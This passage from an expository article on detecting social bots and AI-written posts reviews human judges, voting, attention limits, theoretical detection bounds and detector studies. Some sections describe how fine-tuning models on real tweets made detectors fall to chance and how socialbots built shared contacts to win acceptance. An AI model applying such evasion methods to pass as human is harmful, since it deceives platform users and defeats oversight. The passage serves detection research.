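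Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. In the LinkedIn experiment, readers called 10.6 percent of the altered posts "definitely human" and 5.1 percent of the untouched ones "definitely AI". They already leaned toward answering "human", and their confident mistakes were more common in that direction. La Gatta and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that experience with social media can make people overconfident without making them more accurate. Dislike can also make people confident, and *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* notes that they may call an account a bot because they reject its politics.

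### Pooling judgments

If single judges are unreliable, a platform might have several vote, though whether that helps depends on how good each judge is. If three judges work independently and each has the same chance, p, of catching a particular bot, at least two will catch it with probability p²(3 − 2p). When p is 0.65, the vote catches 72 percent of bots. When p is 0.35, it catches only 28 percent, fewer than one judge would catch alone. Voting strengthens any tendency the judges share, including a tendency to believe that everyone is human.

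This explains why, in Wang and colleagues' table, voting almost eliminated false accusations but left the Chinese workers missing 63 percent of the fakes. When the team simulated adding more votes, those beyond the fourth helped little with genuine profiles. For fake ones, extra votes made no difference among American workers and made the Chinese and Indian results slightly worse. Cresci and colleagues' 24 percent also came from a vote.

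Choosing more accurate judges reduces errors more than adding judges. When Wang and colleagues simulated keeping only workers who had labeled at least 70 percent of profiles correctly, the share of missed fakes fell to 10 percent or less in all three countries. In another simulation, ordinary workers voted first and the most accurate ones decided disputed cases. With about six votes per profile, the rates of missed fakes and of real profiles labeled fake both fell below 1 percent. Real performance would probably be worse, because each worker had judged only 10 or 12 profiles, so some high scorers were lucky, and because the team used the same answers to choose the workers and to test them.

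On a real platform, people report the accounts that bother them rather than voting on every account. In La Gatta and colleagues' experiment, bots made up 26 percent of all accounts, 47 percent of those reported once, 63 percent of those reported twice, and 86 percent of those reported four times, though only seven accounts had exactly four reports. Still, nobody reported 228 of the 305 accounts, including 38 of the 80 bots. Giving more weight to reports from better judges raised F1 from 0.549 to 0.582. The weights came from the judges' scores in the same experiment, so a platform that had to estimate them from past reports might gain less.

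*Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community that debates whether images, videos and sound clips are real. The community judges media rather than accounts, but it is a rare case of people practicing detection in public with an answer to check against. In some posts, the submitter knows the answer and sends it privately to a moderation bot. After 12 hours, the bot publishes it next to an estimate of what the commenters believed.

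The community was right about 72.3 percent of 285 such posts, compared with the 58 percent it would have scored by always answering "real". It caught 80 percent of the AI-made items and wrongly flagged 33 percent of the real ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.3. Its c was about −0.2, meaning that unlike the other judges it leaned toward "AI", which is perhaps unsurprising for a group that exists to look for fakes. During the year, it became more likely to mistake real items for AI.

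Individual comments that gave a reason were right 66 percent of the time. The majority view among such comments was right 85 percent of the time on the 27 posts with four or more of them, but only 45 percent of the time on the 20 posts with three. These samples are too small to show how many commenters are enough. Elmas also found that only about 4 percent of individual comments traced an item to its source, for instance with a reverse image search, while about 21 percent of the bot's summaries of a discussion mentioned such evidence. One person who finds the original photograph can settle a question that a majority would have decided on impressions. But most of those summaries came from posts without a verified answer, so they don't show how much tracing sources improved the community's accuracy.

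People's judgments can also be combined with those of detection software. La Gatta and colleagues found that people and software agreed on individual accounts hardly more often than chance would predict, which is encouraging because judges who make different mistakes can correct each other. The best combination of detectors alone, trained on data from the experiment, had an F1 of 0.745, and adding the human reports raised it to 0.761. Recall did not change, but precision rose from 0.831 to 0.871, which means about three fewer people wrongly flagged in an experiment with 80 bots. The study also reports an F1 of 0.801 for a more elaborate voting scheme, but the precision and recall it lists for that scheme give only 0.743, slightly below the detectors alone.

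## What does limited attention change?

The judges in those tests had only to decide who or what was human. People reading a feed seldom ask themselves that question, and they have much else to look at. In a 1971 essay, the economist Herbert Simon pointed out that information uses up its recipients' attention, so abundant information makes attention scarce. Someone with a hundred posts to get through cannot examine each author as closely as a paid judge examines a profile. Laboratory accuracy is therefore closer to an upper limit on accuracy in a feed than to an estimate of it.

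### How long people look at a post

Researchers usually measure attention on social media by dwell time, which is how long a post stays on the screen. *The User Behavior in Facebook and its Development from 2009 until 2014* (2015) reports that posts stayed on screen for an average of 9.5 seconds before participants clicked on them, and usually between one and ten seconds. Participants viewed 43 posts a day. They spent about as much time on posts by strangers as on posts by friends or companies, though the times for strangers' posts varied more.

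These figures are more than a decade old, and they probably overstate how long people look. They cover only posts that people went on to click, and a post can sit on the screen while its reader looks at something else. In *Limited individual attention and online virality of low-quality information*, Qiu, Oliveira and colleagues (2017) instead counted how often people scrolled and then stopped for at least a second, using about ten million scrolling sessions on Tumblr's mobile app in 2016. The average was about 14 stops a session, with wide variation.

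Many experiments can't show how attention changes as people scroll, because they present posts one at a time, which forces people to attend to each. *Yourfeed* (2022) describes software that imitates a scrolling feed instead. In a trial with 876 people, participants spent less time on each post as the session went on. Someone who would think about a bot's reply for a few seconds at the start of a session might therefore scroll past it without thought near the end.

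Lin, Pennycook and colleagues (2022) used the same software in *Quantifying attention via dwell time and engagement* to study what people do with those seconds. They asked 628 people to browse 120 real posts as they normally would and mark any they would consider sharing. After subtracting the estimated time needed to press the buttons, people looked about 36 percent longer at posts they liked or shared. They also looked slightly longer at sensational posts, by about 4 percent for each standard deviation of sensationalism, but were less willing to share them than credible ones. The sharing was hypothetical, so real behavior may differ. People browsing quickly do seem to judge the content of posts, but the study didn't ask them who or what had written it.

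### Warned and unwarned judges

Ramos's review describes an experiment in which Kober and colleagues had women hold text conversations with either a chatbot or a human experimenter. According to Ramos, women who knew beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot identified the partner correctly 85 percent of the time. Women who did not know this were right 52 percent of the time, about what guessing would achieve.

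Ramos lists a sample of only 21 for the experiment. The review's method for calculating margins of error gives ranges of roughly 65 to 95 percent for the warned judgments and 32 to 71 percent for the unwarned ones. These ranges overlap, so the direction of the effect is plausible but its size is very uncertain. Jones and Bergen's forewarned interrogators also showed that a warning doesn't guarantee success.

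A warning could help by prompting people to ask awkward questions during the conversation, whereas an unsuspecting person has only the memory of an ordinary chat to go on. It could also move the judge's cutoff for calling a partner a machine, without making the judge any more perceptive. If half the partners were machines, a judge with a d′ of about 2.1 and a cutoff midway between the two curves would be right 85 percent of the time. If the same judge were so unsuspecting that they identified only one machine in 25, accuracy would drop to 52 percent. So the unwarned women might have noticed just as much and thought nothing of it. We can't tell from the two percentages which explanation is right.

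Other experiments suggest that people start out with almost no suspicion. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) examined how people judge someone from a written message when the sender might have used AI. Readers who heard nothing about AI judged the sender as if the sender had written every word. Readers who heard that AI use was possible, but not whether it had happened, judged the sender more harshly. The size of that shift gives an estimate of how likely they thought AI use was:

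p = (I_U − I_H) / (I_AI − I_H)

Here I_U is the average impression when AI use is uncertain, and I_H and I_AI are the averages when readers know that a human or an AI wrote the message. For example, if the known human scored 7, the known AI 2 and the uncertain case 6, p would be 0.2. In the experiment, p was 19.4 percent. Assuming that impressions blend in proportion to belief, even readers who were explicitly reminded of possible AI use treated it as about a one-in-five possibility. Readers may be more or less suspicious of an unfamiliar account than of these messages, which came from people who might have had help.

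People respond differently to an account when they don't ask whether it is automated. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert et al. (2026) found that an AI partner created more closeness than a human one, but only when participants believed it was human.

### When is a check worth the trouble?

Ignoring the question is not necessarily careless. Checking an account means opening the profile, scrolling through old posts and perhaps searching for the photograph, and most accounts turn out to be people. A check is worth making when

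p × r × h > c,

where p is the chance that the account is a bot, r is the chance that the check reveals a bot if there is one, h is the harm that finding it would avoid, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose a reader follows 200 accounts, 5 percent of them bots, and a 60-second check detects 70 percent of bots. Checking every account takes 200 minutes and finds 7 of the 10 bots, or about 29 minutes per bot found. This is worthwhile only if finding a bot is worth more to the reader than 29 minutes of their time. Finding a bot that is about to ask for money may well be worth that much, but finding one that posts song lyrics plainly isn't.

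The numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them:

| Share of accounts that are bots | Share of bots that a check reveals | Minutes of checking per bot found |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 7 |
| 5% | 70% | 29 |
| 5% | 24% | 83 |
| 1% | 70% | 143 |

Cresci and colleagues' workers caught 24 percent of the newer spambots, so 70 percent may be too high for a well-made bot. The calculation also leaves out people mistaken for bots. If the check flagged one human in ten, the reader's list would include 19 people as well as the seven bots.

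Readers act on their own estimate of p, the chance that an account is a bot, even when it is wrong. Someone who has never considered that an account might be a bot is in effect using a p of zero, so no check is worth even a second. A warning raises this estimate, which is one reason it could change behavior even if it taught people nothing about what to look for.

The rule also counts only what the reader personally gains and loses. A person who reposts a bot's claim passes some of the harm on to followers, but would have to spend their own time checking it. Each reader can therefore be sensible to skip the check while readers as a whole check far too little. Sharing results would spread the time across more people. If all 1,000 followers of an account could see the result of one 60-second check, it would average 0.06 seconds per follower. This is an argument for having platforms or communities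 do the checking, provided that people have reason to trust the result.

### What readers use instead

Since people can't check everyone, they rely on cues they can see at a glance, such as follower counts, shared contacts and likes. This is a reasonable way to save effort if the cue separates bots from people. Suppose the reader with 200 accounts checks only the 20 that share no contacts with them, and that this group includes five of the ten bots. Twenty minutes of checking would then find 3.5 bots on average, at under six minutes each. But if the bots acquire shared contacts as readily as people do, the 20 accounts will include only one bot on average, and the time per bot found goes back to 29 minutes.

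Bots can acquire shared contacts. Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Socialbot Network* (2011), the source of the Facebook figures that Ferrara and colleagues quote. They created 102 Facebook accounts, which software ran for eight weeks. The accounts posted random quotations as status updates. They began by befriending one another, because earlier research had found that profiles are most attractive when they have close to the network's average number of friends, then about 130 on Facebook. After making some real friends, the bots cut most of their ties to each other.

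The bots then sent one friend request each to 5,053 people chosen at random, and 19.3 percent accepted. The acceptance rate was 22.3 percent for bots with a woman's profile and 15.9 percent for those with a man's. Next, the bots sent requests to 3,517 friends of the people who had accepted, so each request came from an account that shared a friend with the recipient. Of these people, 54.6 percent accepted, and the rate rose to as much as 80 percent when there were many shared friends. The slightly higher figures that Ferrara and colleagues quote come from a 2013 paper by the same group.

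Their word "indiscriminately", for people who accept strangers' requests, is stronger than the 2011 experiment supports, because each person in the random sample received only one request and those who accepted it may have turned down others. The shared contact may not explain all of the jump to 54.6 percent either. The bots had moved on to friends of people who accepted strangers, and those friends may have been unusually willing to do the same. They probably also had more friends than average, since popular people appear on more friend lists, and in the random sample people with more friends accepted more often. Even so, the main point holds, because a shared contact is supposed to mean that somebody you know has vouched for the account, and the bots gained theirs by fooling that person.

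Before sending friend requests, the bots could see email addresses for 2.4 percent of the people who later accepted. Afterwards, they could see them for 71.8 percent. This exposure is the harm, h, that a check would have avoided, and few people probably had it in mind when they pressed "accept".

The faked popularity may also have protected the bots from being reported. In a pilot with 15 accounts that did not befriend each other or post updates, Facebook blocked 93 percent of them. In the main experiment it blocked only 20 of 102 accounts, and all 20 had women's profiles. Boshmaf and colleagues attributed these blocks to users flagging the accounts as spam, and saw no sign that Facebook's own defenses had detected an organized campaign. The pilot was small, and its accounts may have differed from those in the main experiment in other ways.

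Likes and shares are even easier to fake, because a bot can supply them without persuading anybody. *Exposure to social engagement metrics increases vulnerability to misinformation* (2020) tested their influence with Fakey, a game that imitates a feed and mixes articles from mainstream and unreliable sources. Seeing the numbers made players more vulnerable to misinformation. The computer scientist Filippo Menczer co-wrote both Ferrara and colleagues' article and Qiu and colleagues' paper. He told PBS NewsHour that bots exploit this by liking and sharing stories to create false trends, and by mentioning influential people to draw their attention (Akpan, 2017, *Study retracted*).

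Qiu and colleagues explain that waiting for several accounts to make the same claim before believing it does not work well on social media, because people can't see enough of the network to know whether the accounts are independent. Ten accounts that agree may be ten people who each looked into the matter, or ten fake accounts run by one operator.

### Models of competition for attention

If readers can take in only a few posts, then posts compete for their attention, and researchers have built mathematical models of this competition. The models follow "memes", meaning any pieces of information that people pass on, such as links, phrases or pictures. *Coevolution spreading in complex networks* (2019), a review, describes the best-known model, which Lilian Weng and colleagues published in 2012. Each simulated user has a screen, which holds memes recently received from the accounts the user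 follows, and a memory, which holds memes the user has posted. Both have limited room. Users post new memes or repeat ones they have seen, and no meme is better than any other.

In a model by Weng and colleagues, a few memes became hugely popular while most vanished, much as on real platforms. The researchers concluded that limited attention and the structure of a social network are together enough to produce this pattern. Great popularity is therefore weak evidence of merit, because a meme can become popular without it.

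*Competition-induced criticality in a model of meme popularity* (Gleeson, Ward and O'Sullivan, 2013) reduces the model to its simplest form, in which each screen holds only one meme. When a user posts a meme, it replaces the one on each follower's screen, so a meme can gain screens only by displacing others. As a result, each posting of a meme leads, on average, to about one more. Mathematicians call such a process critical. It neither dies out at once nor grows without limit, and it produces cascades of every size. Qiu and colleagues give the resulting distribution as a power law with an exponent of about 1.5, which means that about one in ten memes that reach a given popularity go on to become at least a hundred times more popular.

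Qiu and colleagues added quality to the competition between memes, giving each meme a value between 0 and 1 that could stand for truth, originality or beauty. Their simulated network has 1,000 users with an average of 20 connections each. At each step, one user either posts a new meme, with probability μ, or reshares one of the α most recent messages in their feed. The chance of choosing a particular message is its quality divided by the total quality of those α messages.

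If a feed holds one message of quality 0.9 and one of quality 0.3, the user picks the better one 75 percent of the time. If the worse message appears three times, the feed's total quality is 1.8, and the better message's chance falls to 50 percent. The simulation includes no bots, but an operator with many sybils could fill a feed with copies in this way.

To test how well such a network picks out good memes, Qiu and colleagues ranked memes by quality and by popularity and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if they match and about 0 if they are unrelated. This value fell when users posted more new memes (higher μ) and when they looked at fewer messages (lower α). The highest values of τ required μ of 0.5 or less and α of at least 50. In real data, μ averaged about 0.75 among a million Twitter users, and α averaged about 14 in the Tumblr sessions. When the simulation used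 these averages and reproduced the variation between users, τ was about 0.17.

This last figure comes from a corrected version. The original paper appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in June 2017 and attracted wide coverage, but it was retracted on January 7, 2019. According to an editor's note on Akpan's report, the team cited a software bug and a discrepancy in the modeling. The main result, that overloaded people are more likely to share low-quality information, still holds, according to the note. The claim that limited attention alone can explain why misinformation goes viral does not.

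The correction matters because many people still cite the paper for the idea that truth has no advantage online. The original conclusion was that low-quality information was just as likely to spread widely as high-quality information. The corrected conclusion is that high-quality information has "little advantage", which arguably still understates the difference. Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.17 means that the better of two memes was also the more popular in a little under 59 percent of pairs, a weak but real tendency.

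Qiu and colleagues also compared 742 accurate and 383 inaccurate articles on Facebook and found them equally likely to go viral. However, journalists at a rumor-tracking site had picked the claims from articles already circulating. False stories that nobody shared would seldom have reached them, so the comparison could overstate how often false stories go viral.

The simulation is optimistic when applied to bots, because its users see the quality of every message in view without effort and are limited only by how few they see. On social media, someone who wants to know whether a message came from a person has to spend time finding out, and usually doesn't. Menczer and his co-authors recommend that platforms remove bots that flood feeds with junk, which would leave fewer messages competing for the same attention. Their simulation supports the idea that good information spreads better when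 there are fewer messages, but it contains no bots, so it can't show how much removing them would help.

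## How much can a short message reveal?

Even with unlimited time, a reader would often be unsure whether a person or a bot wrote a single post, because a short message contains few clues. For example, Pangram (2025), a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reports that the word "delve" appeared nearly 15 times as often in AI writing as in human writing in its datasets. But people use "delve" too, and most messages don't contain it, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

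Some invented frequencies show how much a message's length matters. Suppose people use "delve" once in every 10,000 words and an AI model uses it 15 times. The word would then appear in about 3 percent of the model's 20-word posts and 0.2 percent of people's. If half of all posts came from the model, someone who guessed "machine" whenever the word appeared and "human" otherwise would be right 51.4 percent of the time. In 500-word essays, the word would appear in 53 percent of the model's and 5 percent of people's, and the same rule would be right 74 percent of the time. Each use of the word is equally strong evidence in a post or an essay, but it is less likely to appear in a post because a post has fewer words.

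A real detector uses many clues and takes context into account, so it does far better than this rule. It still has the same difficulty with short texts, and Pangram's software doesn't classify texts under 50 words.

### The limit for one message

Some messages are about as likely to come from a person as from a machine, and on those even a perfect detector can only guess. How often this happens depends on how much the two kinds of writing overlap. Let P(x) be the chance that a human message is exactly x, and Q(x) the chance that a machine's message is. The total variation distance between P and Q adds up the differences over all possible messages and halves the result:

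TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

It is 0 if people and machines write the same things equally often, and 1 if they never write the same thing. Suppose there were only three possible replies:

| Reply | Share of human replies | Share of machine replies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lol" | 50% | 30% | 0.2 |
| "Great point!" | 30% | 50% | 0.2 |
| "Source?" | 20% | 20% | 0 |

The differences add up to 0.4, so TV is 0.2. If half the replies come from machines, a judge does best by answering "human" to "lol" and "machine" to "Great point!", and tossing a coin for "Source?". This judge is right 60 percent of the time.

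In general, when the two sources are equally likely, the best possible accuracy on one message is (1 + TV)/2. For each message x, the best guess is the source that writes it more often, which adds half of the larger of P(x) and Q(x) to the judge's accuracy. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their difference, so adding up the larger of P(x) and Q(x) over all messages gives 1 + TV, and half of that is the accuracy. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) gives the same rule as a minimum error rate of ½(1 − TV).

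These results depend on a reply being equally likely to come from a person or a machine. If only one reply in 20 came from a machine, a "Great point!" would have an 8 percent chance of being a machine's, and the best guess for any single reply would be that a person wrote it. An account would have to post "Great point!" six more times than "lol" before it was more likely to be a bot than a person.

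### How evidence adds up

A judge who sees several messages from the same account can combine them. Suppose that the judge is right about each message 60 percent of the time, that the messages are independent, and that the judge goes with the majority of the individual verdicts:

| Messages | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

So a judge who does only slightly better than chance on one message can be nearly certain about an account, given enough messages. The number needed rises steeply as machines write more like people. If the total variation distance (TV) were 0.1 instead of 0.2, each verdict would be right 55 percent of the time, and the judge would need a little over 400 messages to reach 98 percent accuracy.

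Real posts from one account are not independent. A person who writes stiff, formal English will look like a machine in the 101st post as well as the first. A language-model bot keeps the same instructions and character from post to post, and both people and bots return to the same subjects. In the extreme case, if an account posts the same sentence 101 times, the judge learns no more from the wording of all 101 posts than from that of one.

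By a standard formula, if the verdicts on any two posts from an account have a correlation of r, n posts provide about as much evidence as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. When r is 0.1, 101 posts are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and the majority verdict is right roughly 73 percent of the time instead of 98. At that correlation, no number of posts could provide more evidence than ten independent ones.

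Cyborg accounts, which mix human and automated posts, are harder to detect than fully automated ones. If a person writes half of an account's posts and a language model writes the rest, the mixture differs half as much from human writing as the model's posts do, so a judge needs about four times as many posts to tell the account from a person's.

### Limits of detection, and an answer

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used total variation distance to argue that detection will get harder as language models improve. They proved that for any detector

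AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

When the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine messages is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68, and an AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of about 0.55. A detector's recall can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV, so if TV is 0.2 and the detector may wrongly flag only 1 percent of human messages, it can catch at most 21 percent of machine messages.

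The theorem holds for any two distributions, so the argument depends on whether TV shrinks as models improve. This is hard to check because TV is a sum over every possible message. Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁴¹ messages of 30 tokens. Sadasivan and colleagues therefore sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups in web text with those in the output of four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The distance was smaller for larger models. Grouping tokens can hide differences but can't create them, so the true distances are larger than these estimates by an unknown amount.

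Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied within weeks in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023). They accepted the bound but objected that it assumes a detector has only one sample of text. Their main example is a Twitter account that may be a bot, where an investigator can collect many posts. If the posts are independent, the total variation distance between whole collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collection grows, unless people and machines write identically. The number of posts needed for a given AUROC grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single post, which is why halving TV quadrupled the number of messages in the calculation above.

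That growth rate is the unfavorable case, where every message is a weak clue. If instead one in ten of a bot's messages is something no person would write, and the rest are exactly like a person's, TV is again 0.1. But 22 messages then have a 90 percent chance of including at least one giveaway.

Chakraborty and colleagues also extended their result to posts that depend on one another. They assumed that posts fall into separate groups, such as topics, with dependence only inside each group, and found that detection takes more posts but remains possible. The assumption of separate groups is doubtful for an account with one persistent style, because all its posts then belong to a single group. Each new post enlarges that group and raises the number of posts required, so collecting more may never be enough.

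The experiments support the general idea better than the exact figures. The AUROC of several existing detectors rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as passages got longer. In another test, the estimated best possible AUROC rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for six-word sequences. The 0.97 is probably inflated, because with only 500 passages of each kind, most six-word sequences appear just once, and even two batches of human writing would look almost completely different. A simple classifier also improved from 0.73 to 0.97 when given two samples instead of one. If scores follow bell curves, two independent samples should have raised it only to about 0.81, so something else about the paired test probably helped.

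The two papers are compatible. Sadasivan and colleagues' bound applies to whatever text the judge has, and Chakraborty and colleagues show that the bound loosens as the text accumulates. This helps a platform investigating an account with hundreds of posts, but not a reader looking at one reply from a new account. It also doesn't help an investigator facing many sybils that have each posted only once or twice, unless other evidence shows that the accounts belong together.

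### Detectors on short texts

Many text detectors measure how predictable each token is to a language model and average the results, because machine writing tends to be more predictable. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) tested three such detectors on encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews, and on machine text from two small models. They set a separate cutoff for each passage length so that each detector wrongly flagged 5 percent of human passages. The table shows the percentage of machine passages caught by the simplest detector, log-likelihood, and the best one, Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two language models.

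| Length in tokens | Log-likelihood | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 11% |
| 20 | 5% | 13% |
| 50 | 10% | 22% |
| 100 | 21% | 29% |
| 200 | 36% | 59% |

Flagging 5 percent of passages at random would catch 5 percent of the machine-written ones, so log-likelihood was useless at 10 or 20 tokens. A full 280-character post on X has about 60 tokens, and at that length even Binoculars would miss about three in four machine-written passages.

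Janga and Zhan also derived how long a text must be for a detector of this kind to reach a chosen recall. If human tokens have an average score of μ₀ with standard deviation σ₀, and machine tokens have μ₁ and σ₁, the minimum length is

n = (1/ρ) × ((z_F σ₀ + z_R σ₁) / (μ₁ − μ₀))²,

where z_F and z_R are points on the standard bell curve that correspond to the permitted false-positive rate and the desired recall. The factor ρ is the fraction of tokens that count as independent, since neighboring words depend on each other just as posts from one account do. In a simulation with ρ at 0.54 and a gap between the averages of a quarter of a standard deviation, catching 80 percent of machine texts with 1 percent false positives took 298 tokens. For the real log-likelihood detector, they estimate that 80 percent recall with 5 percent false positives would take about 1,100 tokens, several times more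 than a typical post contains.

A cutoff that works on long texts can also fail on short ones. An average over ten tokens varies far more than an average over 200, so human passages cross the cutoff more often. When Janga and Zhan applied the 200-token cutoff for Binoculars to 10-token passages, it flagged 29 percent of the human ones. Doing the same with log-likelihood flagged only 1 percent, because short human passages score lower on that measure. The detector then flags few human passages but even fewer machine-written ones.

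Other researchers also find more errors on short texts. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), human texts that a detector mistook for AI averaged 221 words, compared with 421 for those it judged correctly. The most common length among the misclassified texts was 34 words. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that a detector flagged shorter human posts as AI more often, even when all the posts exceeded its recommended minimum of 1,000 characters.

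Commercial detectors have done much better in some tests. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three of them, including Pangram and GPTZero, with an open-source detector. Pangram still made very few errors on passages of 50 words or fewer, while the others became less reliable. According to a summary by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, Pangram's AUROC never fell below 0.998, and GPTZero's was still 0.96 on short passages. So a short text can contain plenty of evidence if the machine that wrote it has an obvious style. Whether social media bots do depends on how their operators set them up.

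### Posts from models trained on tweets

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, examined this using 505,159 AI-written posts on 11 contentious subjects, including abortion, Brexit and climate change. They generated the posts with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and two of Meta's Llama models, both as released and after further training on real tweets (fine-tuning). They compared these posts with 11,000 human tweets from before March 2022, when AI-written posts were rare.

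The unmodified models were easy to catch. The best detector, which had trained on posts from the same model, reached 99.9 percent accuracy on GPT-4o. It could have relied on obvious differences, since GPT-4o's posts were longer than people's, contained far more emojis, and seldom linked to anything or mentioned other users. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), a survey, warns that because chatbots tend to write more than people, a detector can learn to treat length itself as a sign of AI and wrongly flag people who write at length.

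Fine-tuning removed most of these differences, and accuracy on GPT-4o fell to 72 percent. That detector had been trained on posts from the same fine-tuned model, an advantage a platform would rarely have. Detectors trained only on posts from unmodified models did little better than chance. GPTZero, which Dawkins and colleagues used without modification, dropped from 94.5 percent on the unmodified GPT-4o to 49.4 percent on the fine-tuned version.

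Dawkins and colleagues also asked 250 people to judge tweets, because fine-tuning might have left oddities that people would notice but software would miss. Participants judged 61 percent of tweets correctly in the test with the unmodified GPT-4o and 54 percent in the test with the fine-tuned version.

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*. They had nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, write one-sentence replies in the style of particular users on X, Bluesky and Reddit. A classifier trained on each model's replies and an equal number of human ones told the two apart with at least 85 percent accuracy. After the team optimized the models to sound more human, accuracy was still 70 to 80 percent.

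Machine-written messages were hardest to detect on X and easiest on Reddit. Pagan and colleagues suggest that conversation on Reddit is more varied, and so harder to imitate. They consider emotional tone, including how hostile or positive a message is, the clearest remaining sign of a machine. But in their own analysis, average word length became the most useful measure on all three platforms after optimization, so tone is better described as the difference that optimization reduced least.

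Dawkins and colleagues call fine-tuned models "virtually undetectable" in realistic conditions, whereas Pagan and colleagues write that AI text remains "clearly distinguishable". Most of the disagreement disappears when similar cases are set side by side:

| Who wrote the AI posts | What the judge had learned from | Accuracy on one post |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, unmodified (Dawkins and colleagues) | The same model's posts | 99.9% |
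| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned (Dawkins and colleagues) | The same model's posts | 80% |
| Open-weight models, optimized (Pagan and colleagues) | The same model's posts | 70–80% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned (Dawkins and colleagues) | The same model's posts | 72% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned (Dawkins and colleagues) | Other fine-tuned models' posts | 60–69% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned (Dawkins and colleagues) | Unmodified models' posts | 50–51% |
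| GPT-4o, fine-tuned (Dawkins and colleagues) | Nothing (human readers) | 54% |

Pagan and colleagues always trained their detector on the output of the model it had to catch. Dawkins and colleagues' detectors scored about the same when trained this way, and their alarming results come from detectors that weren't. The models also differed. Eight of Pagan and colleagues' nine were small, and fine-tuning had mixed effects on them, sometimes making the replies easier to detect. In Dawkins and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning always made posts harder to detect, especially for GPT-4o, the most capable model in either study. Dawkins and colleagues also generated standalone tweets about a subject, while Pagan and colleagues imitated individual users' replies.

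Neither study settles whether Sadasivan and colleagues are right to assume that better models write more like people. Dawkins and colleagues found that larger models were harder to detect after fine-tuning. Pagan and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was no more convincing than an 8-billion-parameter one. They also found that models trained as assistants were less convincing than models without that training. Both teams used models from 2025 or earlier, and today's are much more capable.

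The accuracies in the table also give a lower bound on the total variation distance (TV). No judge can be more accurate than (1 + TV)/2, so a detector with 72 percent accuracy implies a TV of at least 0.43. A tweet from the fine-tuned GPT-4o therefore contains considerably more evidence than the example with a TV of 0.2, but human readers and detectors trained on other models mostly fail to use it. How much a judge gains from seeing more posts depends on its accuracy on each one. If the posts are independent, a majority vote over 11 of them would raise the detector with 72 percent accuracy to 94 percent, whereas a detector with 51 percent accuracy would reach only about 58 percent with 101 posts.

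### From messages to accounts

In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) measured how much pooling helps in practice. They trained detectors on Reddit and Telegram messages in 17 languages, pairing each real user's message with an AI model's imitation of that user. To keep the detectors from relying on message length, they had the models write messages about as long as the originals.

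The best detector had an AUROC of 0.97 on messages from users it had not seen in training. It still scored 0.92 on messages of 50 characters or fewer, and it scored 0.99 on those longer than 150. Scores were similar in most languages but fell to about 0.73 in Chinese.

These results are for imitations by two known models. The harder test used Fox8-23, a collection of Twitter accounts that team member Filippo Menczer and another researcher had earlier identified as language-model bots. None of the detectors had trained on it, and the AUROC for a single message was only about 0.72. When the team averaged the scores of 20 messages from each account, one detector's AUROC rose from 0.72 to about 0.97, and with all available messages it reached 0.989.

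Theory predicts roughly this result for messages that partly depend on one another. If scores follow bell curves, 20 independent messages should have raised the AUROC from 0.72 to more than 0.99. About ten independent messages would have been enough to reach 0.97, so each message in an account was worth about half of an independent one. This rough estimate suggests that the dependence between an account's posts slows the accumulation of evidence without stopping it.

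The Fox8-23 bots were probably easier to catch than most language-model bots today, because they date from 2023 and researchers found them through posts that revealed what they were. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that their detectors may struggle against more advanced bots, and they advise against using the detectors to ban accounts without human review. They also expect better results from combining the text scores with an account's posting times and contacts.

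## Which features of an account reveal automation?

Evidence about whether software runs an account can come from its messages, creation date, profile, contacts and times of activity. Researchers call each measurable property of this kind a feature, and Ferrara and colleagues sort the features that detectors use into six classes: user, friends, network, content, sentiment and timing.

*Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) lists the 1,150 features used by BotOrNot, Indiana University's Twitter bot detector, later renamed Botometer, and explains how to compute them. There are so many because most measurements produce a list of values, and the software reduces each list to eight numbers: the minimum, maximum, median, mean, standard deviation, skewness (how lopsided the values are), kurtosis (how extreme the outliers are) and entropy (how evenly the values spread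 out). For grammar, the software sorts words into nine types, such as verbs and pronouns, and measures the number and proportion of each type in every tweet. Summarizing each of the resulting 18 lists with eight statistics gives 144 features.

### The six classes

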